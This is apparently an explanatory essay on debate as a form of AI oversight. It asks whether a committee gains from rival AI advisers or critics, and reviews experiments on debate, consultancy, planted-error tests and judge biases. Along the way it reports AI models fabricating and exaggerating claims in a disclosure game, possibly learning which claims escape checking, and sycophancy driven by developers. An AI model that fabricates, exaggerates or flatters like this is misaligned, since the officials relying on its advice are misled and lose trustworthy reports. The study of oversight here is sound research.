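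The same instructions affected other models differently. In the smaller version of the game, where half of the 12 details were checkable, GPT-4.1 mini made almost no false claims but left out details worth about half of the total weight in its score. Grok left out only 8% by weight but exaggerated far more. A committee that gives two models opposite instructions can't assume they will pursue their goals equally hard. If the adviser against the barrier pursues its goal less hard, the appendix may stay hidden even though the prompt made the two advisers rivals.

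The argument from *Advocates* also changes when the advisers are models. A human adviser spends their own time searching, whereas the user or the developer pays for a model's computing time. A bonus can't motivate the model, and it doesn't cut a search short to save itself effort. But it can still stop reading early, and assigning one model to each side might help, because each would have something specific to look for. Dewatripont and Tirole's proof doesn't establish this, though it is a plausible guess about prompting.

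### Interests that both developers share

Few of the interests of the companies behind the models concern flood barriers, but the companies do want officials to keep using their products. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can increase use through sycophancy and signs of trustworthiness, instead of giving users information that makes answers easier to verify. The argument is theoretical, but it points to an interest that rival developers share. If both companies' models lean towards what the chair seems to want, the committee is in the second row of the table, with two advisers who want the same outcome, but believes it is in the first.

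On some questions the shared interest would be more direct. If the committee were voting on a tax on data centres, two rival AI companies would probably both want it to fail. That preference could affect their models' arguments only through training or added instructions from the developer, and it might not affect them at all. If it did, using a competitor's model as the second adviser would not protect the committee, because the companies would agree about the tax even though they compete for customers. Their interests would be opposed on a contract that only one of them could win.

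Even advisers with opposed interests may share errors, which the economic models mostly leave out because their advisers understand the evidence they hold.

### Which claims the committee can check

Some claims in a debate about the barrier fit the model by Milgrom and Roberts quite well, because the committee can check them. It can search the appendix for a quotation that an adviser may have invented, or redo the addition in a table. Other claims are closer to those in the model by Krishna and Morgan, because nobody can look up how often the river will flood in 2060, or how much weight a family's home should have compared with a warehouse. On those claims, rivalry may give the committee more arguments to choose from without giving it a reason to believe any of them.

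Making claims checkable helps only if someone checks them. In the smaller version of the game that Mahmud and colleagues devised, the receiver had only two to four checks for 12 details, and Kimi K2 did well as a sender by fabricating and exaggerating aggressively. It did worse in a larger version, where the receiver caught its fabrications more often. Grok fabricated at comparable levels, but the receiver caught it much less often, so knowing that some claims will be checked may teach a capable adviser which ones to falsify.

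### Where the comparison with lawyers holds

People often defend staged debate by comparing it to a trial, where lawyers argue for clients they may not believe and a judge or jury decides. The comparison is partly sound. A lawyer's private opinion of the case matters little, because the role gives the lawyer a motive to look for weaknesses in the other side's evidence. A prompt can assign the same role to a model. Both trials and staged debates work best when the dispute depends on documents that everyone can inspect.

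The motives behind the role are much weaker for a model. A lawyer may earn more by winning, either directly or by attracting clients. A lawyer caught lying may face a penalty or lose the right to practise, and one who escapes formal sanction will probably still have to appear before the same judge again. By default, a general-purpose model carries nothing from one committee's debate into the next. The committee can cancel its subscription, but this punishes the developer, whose reputation hardly depends on one conversation among millions. Mahmud and colleagues built a penalty for false claims into their game because sanctions and loss of reputation deter such claims in real markets. A committee can describe a penalty in a prompt but cannot impose it.

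Courts also don't rely entirely on rivalry to bring out evidence. According to International Arbitration, a law firm's website, parties in common-law proceedings have a duty of full disclosure, whereas parties in civil-law systems usually don't have to produce evidence that weakens their case. A common-law litigant may therefore have to hand over damaging documents.

In many staged debates, the committee can solve this part of the problem more simply by giving both advisers the whole file, which it already has. Neither adviser can then keep a document from the committee, but both can fail to mention the page that matters, and the committee may never turn to it. Unlike a court, the committee can also start a new conversation and have each model argue the opposite side. If the model that defended the barrier now brings up the appendix, the committee learns about it even if that model has no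 stake in the verdict.

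## What judges gain from debates between models not trained to debate

The economic models explain when rival advisers should reveal the truth, but a committee also needs to know how often people who read a debate reach the right answer. Several teams have measured this using existing models, without training them to debate. In a typical inference-only experiment, researchers pick questions whose answers they know, prompt two models to argue, and check whether a person or a weaker model answers more accurately after reading the arguments.

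### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The first success came with human debaters. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. Two debaters read a story, and each defended a different answer to a question about it. The judge could read only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, and decided when to end the debate. In consultancy, the format used for comparison, the judge questioned a single person, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

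Judges were right after 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The debates were shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by quoting what the other side left out. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed or underused important evidence.

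When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. About a third of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% if it defended a right one. An opponent can't add much if the judge can already tell that the first adviser is lying. Models have become far more persuasive since 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

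Khan and colleagues (2024) obtained the gain with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same collection of stories. As a rough substitute for training, they had each debater write several drafts and kept the one that the judge model rated most persuasive. Debate helped both human and model judges, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This was encouraging because persuasive debaters might just as easily have misled the judges.

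### When the judge can see everything

A judge who can't read the source learns something from almost any honest quotation. The committee usually has the whole cost-benefit analysis, so it matters more whether debate still helps when the judge can read the source too.

Two years before the DeepMind experiment on debate training, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested what judges gain from debates between models not trained to debate, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strengths served as judges. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

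When the article was hidden, three of the four judges did better after a debate than when they answered from the question alone. But every judge did better with the article than after a debate. If the committee has the appendix, reading it is likely to help more than reading what two advisers choose to quote from it.

On the text-based tasks without the information gap, the results depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than on its own, while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could be due to chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues regarded the two judges of medium strength as the most informative, and concluded that debate helped them slightly or not at all. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

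Kenton and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that these experiments are only a proxy for debate training, because nobody had trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. The weak results therefore don't settle whether a developer should expect debate to work as a training method. An official taking advice would be using prompted models anyway, so the results are direct evidence for that use, though they come from models now at least two generations old. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judges were poorly prepared for the task, because developers tune models to answer questions rather than to weigh two opposing cases.

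### Why consultancy can be too easy to beat

Debate beat consultancy on every task in the 2024 experiments, including those where it hardly improved on the judge's own answer. Part of the reason is that the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who simply believed it would be right 50% of the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose its own side, it chose the right answer to 84% of the questions in the text tasks without a hidden article. A committee that believed such an adviser would be right 84% of the time, which would be hard for a debate to improve on.

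Michael and colleagues deliberately chose the harsher version, which represents the worst case of training on human approval, in which a model has learned to defend falsehoods that people can't detect. It is a sensible comparison for someone who fears a deceptive adviser, but it exaggerates what a second adviser adds when the concern is an honest adviser's occasional mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it prefers. Judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. In open debate, one debater defends its preferred answer and the other opposes it. Judges rejected many more of the wrong answers than in open consultancy, but also more of the right ones.

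Overall accuracy can hide this trade. Suppose an adviser is right on 80 questions out of 100, and a committee that hears only this adviser accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. The committee accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, so it decides correctly 74 times. Now suppose an opponent joins in, and the committee accepts 10 wrong answers instead of 18 but rejects 16 right ones instead of 8. It still decides correctly 74 times. The change is an improvement only if building a useless barrier is worse than failing to build a useful one.

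### One critique from a stronger model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes the comparison fairer to both debate and consultancy. In debate, a strong model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family then judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer writes and defends a solution it believes is correct, and there is no critic. The judge sees the whole problem in every version, so there is no information gap.

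The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. For each kind of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. A judge that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 37.8%, because it would never catch a wrong solution.

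Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. On the puzzles, the gains were about 14 points for Gemini and 16 for Claude Opus. On code, the larger Qwen models gained about 14 points, but only 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt, so the paper reports a range of 7 to 16 points. The smaller Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed no measurable change on code.

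Most of the benefit came from catching mistakes. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. On code, adding a second consultant made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge, presumably because it added more advocacy without an independent check.

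#### Two conditions

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate didn't help, the critic scored about the same as a judge who saw only the solution, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. Every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough to make a critic useful.

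To measure how often judges did their own checking, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Judges in the successful pairings did so 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it started summarising what each side said instead.

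A committee could make the same mistake with the flood barrier. If one adviser says the repair bills appear twice and the other denies it, the members might just record that the advisers disagreed. To use what the first adviser found, they need to add up the lines themselves.

The evidence for the two conditions is weak, because both failed in the same two pairings. Five pairings are too few to tell which condition matters more, or whether both only reflect how capable the models are.

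Judges got almost all of the benefit from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and that statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. That agrees with the 2024 finding about the number of rounds. It also means that much of what is called debate in these experiments is closer to a review by a second expert.

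#### The revised account

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, revised their explanation in June 2026 after adding mathematics problems. In the updated results, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. The revised explanation puts more weight on whether the judge has a minimum level of ability, which varies by subject. Judges below that level summarise the arguments or make elementary arithmetic errors when they try to check them. The full results, given in macro-F1, also allow a comparison with a judge who sees only the solution.

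| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With self-defence | With full debate | With one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Code | Qwen 122B, 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen 35B, 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
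| Mathematics | Qwen 122B, 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 35B, 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

The mathematics rows show a second way consultancy can be a weak comparison. Letting the proposer defend its solution made all three judges worse, by 7 to 11 points, because they believed the defence. For gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by 6 points but is no better than showing the judge only the solution. For the larger Qwen pair, debate gains about 15 points over consultancy but only 5 over showing the solution alone. On the puzzles and on code, the successful pairings keep their gains against both comparisons.

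The revised post also gives a less favourable account of the judges. For the larger Qwen pair, one of the successful pairings, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some drop would be expected anyway, because critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. The high rates of checking in the paper seem to conflict with this, but a judge can redo a calculation and still follow the critic's lead. The paper also found that judges in successful pairings end up within about 3 points of the critic's own score, so they seem to gain the critic's ability without adding to it.

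In the comments, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts evenly, and that debate tends to produce such judges. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, on which the gains from debate are smaller but real. Debate added 10.8 points for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus on the puzzles, and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. In mathematics it added 2.5 points for that pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The researcher also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, so the experiment tests an assisted grader rather than debate. This distinction matters more for the theory than for an official, who can ask for either.

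### People who don't know the answer

The judge and debaters in those experiments were all models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, has the best recent evidence on human judges. Its five experiments collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. The experiments involved no hidden documents, but participants were not allowed to look anything up.

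The questions concerned ten technologies that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. For example, participants had to say whether McKinsey expects thousands of working quantum computers by 2030, or only the first one. They chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, at up to 100 words a turn, and chose again. Another group questioned a single copy, which had to defend either the true statement or the false one.

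| | Read a debate | Questioned one consultant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Among the people in this table who changed their minds after a debate, almost five moved towards the truth for every one who moved away from it. After a consultancy, about as many moved away from the truth as towards it, as one would expect if they mostly followed whichever side the consultant had to defend. Yet consultancy raised their confidence more than debate did. A committee that felt much surer after talking to one chatbot would therefore have little reason to treat its confidence as a sign that it was right.

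The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't establish that people who read a debate are good at these questions. The group began below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because the researchers made sure that about half of the participants held a false belief about the general topic, and wrote each false statement to fit that belief. It ended only modestly above 50%. If 92 people guessed at random, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 were right. The two groups also finished only 9 points apart, which could be chance in samples this small.

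Some of what people learn from a debate may carry over to other questions on the same topic. A further 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question under debate, but this was not significantly better than guessing.

### Model judges reading the same debates

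The same debates helped model judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Debate was no better than consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

The paper's explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks. The model judges had probably been trained on the facts already, so the debaters could tell them little. The human participants could read everything the debaters wrote, and no article was hidden from them, but they didn't know the subject, which in effect gave them a different kind of information gap. This would explain why the results for people resemble those from the hidden-story experiments, while the results for models resemble the 2024 results without an information gap.

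Gemini 3 Flash chose the true statement 92.9% of the time before reading any arguments. A participant who had asked that model and believed its answer would have done far better than the average person who read a debate. Debate is more useful when there is a reason not to trust a model's direct answer, for instance because the model might be wrong in a way that another model could expose.

Small models were unreliable judges. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but 42.4% when it came second. If a committee asked a small model to read a debate and report the winner, the answer might depend mostly on which side spoke first.

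### Several judges

The October 2026 paper also tested ways of combining several people's judgments, as a committee would. People read the debates separately, and the researchers afterwards sorted those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted in proportion to each person's stated confidence, the result was right in 45.8% of the groups before the debate and 65.3% afterwards.

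These are the largest gains for people in the paper, but much of the extra gain follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. If each of three people independently has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the group does worse than its members when p is below a half and better when p is above it. If a debate raises each person's chance from 46% to 59%, a gain of 13 points, the majority's chance rises from 44% to 63%, a gain of 19. The actual figures are very similar. Among the 216 people in the groups, 43 changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points, and the majority gained 19. Voting made better use of what people had learned from the debate, but it didn't make the debate more informative.

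Weighting votes by confidence helped only slightly, giving the right answer after the debate in 2 more of the 72 groups than simple voting did. Weighting makes sense only if confident people are more often right, and in this study they were. Among people who judged alone or in human groups, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with some overconfidence, since judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

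Group discussion didn't improve judges' accuracy in another experiment. The 127 participants read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2% and their confidence was about 5 points higher. Since committees can hardly avoid discussion, this result suggests that each member should write down an answer before it starts.

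Panels of models did worse. After debating, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them prompted to hold false beliefs, chose the right answer 49% of the time by majority vote and 44% of the time when they had to reach a consensus. Increasing the panel from three to seven models made no significant difference.

### Judges who already have a view

Committee members are rarely as neutral about a policy question as readers are about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried that judges would rule for whatever they already believed, and two recent studies measure judges' beliefs before the debate.

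Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared how judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have firm opinions. Debate again did better than consultancy, although people gained less than in the 2026 study, where they were less accurate to begin with. Model judges given a human persona were more accurate than either the human judges or the models without a persona.

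The 2026 study deliberately used unfamiliar topics, so its participants' beliefs were weaker. Those with a false belief about the general topic were right 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% afterwards. Those with a true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Accuracy rose sharply among participants with a false belief, but they were still wrong more than half the time. These subgroups are small, and neither change is statistically significant on its own.

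Results were less consistent for models with an assigned belief. When a prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same kind of prompt, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt gave conflicting instructions, to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so part of the difference may reflect how each model follows instructions. These results are weak evidence about how a politician with firm beliefs would react.

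### How far the questions resemble policy

Every accuracy figure depends on an answer key, and the key itself can be disputed. Michael and colleagues told their judges to choose the answer the question writer had marked correct. The debaters sometimes thought that answer was arguable or wrong, and their ratings imply that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. Michael and colleagues point out that in real use, an ambiguous question has to be settled according to the judge's situation, purposes and values. The debaters would need to know these, and a debater could exploit the ambiguity by persuading the judge to accept a reading of the question that favors its side.

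Only part of the question "Is the flood barrier worth its cost?" has a definite right answer. Double-counting the repair bills is a definite error, like a bug in a program. Both advisers can see the document, and a member who is shown the two lines can check them. The code and puzzle experiments are the closest to this case, and in them a capable critic raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points. The judges in those experiments were models, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

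The question of how often the river will flood in 2060 is harder to match with any of these experiments, because nobody can look up the answer and so neither adviser can quote a line that settles it. The question of how to weigh homes against warehouses has no answer key. An experiment could measure whether a debate changes people's minds about such a question, but not whether the change was an improvement. The 2026 study left out politically divisive subjects for this reason, and Michael and colleagues caution that debate might work differently on them.

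Most of the experiments also make the judge's job easier by offering two statements, one of which is true. But a committee's two advisers could both be wrong. For example, one might argue for the barrier and the other for a cheaper barrier, when the best choice is to move the houses.

### When a staged debate has helped, and by how much

In the 2026 studies, which hid no source from the judge, the clear gains in plain accuracy for single judges ranged from 2.5 points, for a Qwen judge in mathematics, to 16 points, for people reading about unfamiliar technologies. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a gain over consultancy and the second is a gain over the readers' own earlier answers. Gains can be larger when the judge can't read the source. Khan and colleagues reported a gain of about 28 points, for both human and model judges, over judges who answered without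 seeing the story or a debate. In the successful cases, the debate gave judges something they lacked and could use, such as a hidden passage, an unfamiliar fact or a flaw they had overlooked. When the judge already knew as much as the debaters, or was too weak to follow them, the effect was usually close to zero or negative.

How much a committee could gain also depends on how likely it is to be right without the debate. In the 2026 study, 19 of the 54 people who started wrong (35%) corrected themselves, and 4 of the 38 who started right (11%) changed to the wrong answer. If those rates held for everyone, a debate would help groups that start out right less than about 77% of the time and harm groups that start out right more often. The counts are small, and better-informed people would probably be harder to mislead, so the threshold is only a rough guide. But a committee whose staff had already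 checked the analysis and found the double count would have little to gain from a debate and might be talked out of the right answer.

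## What an official can conclude from a staged debate

Accuracy rates measure how often judges are right over many debates, but an official usually has only one debate to go on. Suppose the committee asks an AI critic to look for a serious flaw in the flood-barrier analysis, and the critic reports that it found none. The more likely the critic was to find such a flaw if one existed, the more this report should reassure the committee.

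The theory of debate training assumes that the critic plays near-optimally and gains by exposing any flaw the judge can recognise. If that critic doesn't object, its silence is strong evidence that the analysis has no such flaw. Silence from the committee's critic is weaker evidence, because nobody has established how skilled it is or whether it was trying hard.

### Silence and objections

Suppose the committee puts the chance of a serious flaw at 30% before it hears from the critic. The critic catches a share c of serious flaws and wrongly objects to a share f of sound analyses. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

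P(flaw | silence) = 0.3(1 − c) / [0.3(1 − c) + 0.7(1 − f)]

P(flaw | objection) = 0.3c / (0.3c + 0.7f)

If 300 of 1,000 such analyses have a serious flaw, a critic that catches 90% of flaws and never objects falsely stays silent about 730 of them, the 700 sound ones and the 30 flawed ones it missed. The chance that an analysis is flawed when this critic stays silent is therefore 30 in 730, or about 4%. A critic that catches only 40% of flaws misses 180, so the chance rises to 180 in 880, or about 20%. If the committee can't tell which of these critics it has and considers them equally likely, the chance of a flaw after silence is 13%.

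If 300 of 1,000 analyses are flawed, a critic that catches 90% of flaws but also objects to 80% of sound analyses will object to 270 flawed analyses and 560 sound ones. An objection from this critic therefore raises the chance of a flaw only from 30% to about 33%.

| Flaws caught | Sound analyses objected to | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
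| 90% | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 18% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | Never silent | 30% |

The last row describes a critic prompted to attack the analysis and never concede. Because this critic always objects, the committee learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to judge the objection on its merits.

A passive critic gives the committee false reassurance, while an indiscriminate one may lead it to reject good work. The indiscriminate critic is easier to correct for, because the committee can examine its objections but has nothing to examine when a passive critic stays silent. If the members recognise 90% of the valid objections in the third row and wrongly accept 10% of the false ones, they uphold 243 valid objections and 56 false ones, so an upheld objection has an 81% chance of being valid.

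### Testing the critic on planted errors

A committee can estimate c, the chance that the critic catches a flaw that exists, by giving the critic documents that contain known errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. If a document had a 30% chance of containing a flaw before review and the systems never raised false objections, that chance would fall to about 11% when the best system raised no objection and to about 23% when the worst raised none.

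The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, but someone using all of them would also have had to read all their comments. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A critic might also be more likely to miss maintenance costs left out of a flood-barrier analysis than repair bills counted twice. The critic's silence would then be weaker evidence that the analysis is complete than that the figures in it are right.

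Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, which is relatively close to policy analysis. Their best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. In a separate comparison using machine-learning papers, the same system made about 16 comments per well-received paper and 22 per weak one. An official can therefore learn something about a paper's quality from the number of comments, but almost nothing from the fact that the system made some. A committee has to ask specifically for serious flaws, because otherwise it will get objections to whatever it submits.

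Estimating f, the share of sound documents that draw a false objection, requires testing sound documents as well as flawed ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers and also had the systems review clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on clean copies were clearly false, according to automated checks and panels of models. But this is a percentage of comments, and f is a percentage of documents, which can be much higher. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 comments on the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and 12 of the comments (9%) were false. If each false comment fell on a different paper, 80% of the papers received one.

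The same experiment shows why a committee should test the exact model and prompt it intends to use. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a short prompt that only asked for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, caught 28.8% with the short prompt and 61.0% with detailed instructions. With the short prompt, it wrote no programs to check the calculations.

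Asking a critic for more scrutiny can also make it raise more false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on planted errors in legal citations. The models caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of the hardest errors in court opinions, and often missed the others because they accepted a citation that was merely on the same topic. With a stricter prompt, they caught more errors but also rejected more valid citations. False alarm rates also vary between models. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 flagged 47% of correct database queries as defective and o3-mini flagged none. The test used only 15 queries, the differences between models were not statistically significant, and both models are old.

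The committee's staff could run such a test on old cost-benefit analyses they have already checked thoroughly. They would plant double counts, wrong discount rates and missing costs in some copies and leave others unchanged. A small test would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the critic caught 18 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. When the critic raised no objection, the chance of a flaw would then be between 1% and 11%.

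A larger test would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show that planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, so he made the test harder by deleting text. *FLAWS* (2025) reports that errors planted by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that some planted errors may not be errors at all. Providers also update some models without changing their names, as Litvak notes, so the critic the staff tested in spring may be a different model by autumn.

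### Comparing the critic with the judge

Even with a good catch rate, debate may add little if the committee's own staff would have caught the same errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore proposes auditing two conditions before anyone relies on debate: the critic must outperform the judge, and the judge must verify what the critic says.

The staff could test the first condition by reviewing the same test documents without help. Their overall score matters less than the errors that only the critic found. Suppose the staff catch 14 of 20 errors and the critic catches 12, including 4 that the staff missed. The critic catches fewer errors, but together they could catch 18. Reaching 18 depends on the staff recognising valid objections, so the test should also include a round in which they read the critic's comments and decide which to accept.

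### Checking claims instead of weighing testimony

When the members check a claim against the document themselves, they depend much less on an adviser's reliability and gain some protection from rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, to use jargon or logical fallacies, or to exploit first impressions. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

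Participants who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Looking at physical evidence may have helped them, but careful readers may also have been more likely to mention it. Nobody in this experiment was told to check the evidence, so the effect of such an instruction is unknown.

A committee can also make some checks that don't depend on an adviser's skill or motive. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organiser checking a schedule for conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the AI says in its defence. In their model, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false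 claim, so an answer that merely clarifies something may suggest where to look next but isn't evidence.

Suppose the flood-barrier analysis has 40 lines and one of them is wrong. Checking ten lines at random gives a 25% chance of finding it. More checks would raise that chance, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each one is also another opportunity to make a mistake. If a member wrongly faults 2% of correct lines, a sound analysis has about an 18% chance of failing at least one of ten checks.

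Random checks of single lines wouldn't expose the double count. The members would have to compare pairs of lines, and 40 lines make 780 pairs. A critic is most useful here because it can point to the right pair, and comparing two definitions takes only a few minutes. But if the critic never mentions that pair, the members have no practical way to find it by chance.

### Choosing sides, swapping them and adding judges

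If the advisers choose their own sides, an adviser's decision to attack the analysis is some evidence against it. Carro and colleagues found that models tend to pick the side the judge seems to favour, so the prompt should not reveal what the chair wants. A test with planted errors should also let the advisers choose their sides, since a model that is free to agree may agree too readily.

Repeating the debate with the sides swapped helps show whether a side won because it had the stronger case or the better debater. If the committee sides with the same company's model both times, that model is probably the better debater. If the committee rejects the barrier both times, the verdict is less likely to depend on which model argued which side. But the second verdict is not independent confirmation, because the same two models argued both times. Different members should read the second debate,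 since those who read the first already know most of the arguments.

Speaking order also needs to be swapped. In the detective debates, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and those in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the second speaker had the advantage. Since a committee can't assume that a particular speaker is favoured, it can give half its members the debate in one order and half in the other, as long as neither side's text refers to something the other hasn't said yet.

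Several judges can outvote one member's mistake, but not a mistake that most of them share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that a model for scoring texts against written criteria had confidently gotten wrong. They gave the same wrong answer as that model in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. A committee that uses three models to judge a debate would therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

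*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that mixed panels of seven models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model did slightly worse. People who talked a debate over with two models showed no significant gain. Requiring consensus made agreement less informative. In panels of three copies of one model, members in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time when they were free to disagree and 53.8% when the panel had to agree. A committee that wants to know how divided its judges are should therefore record each judge's verdict separately.

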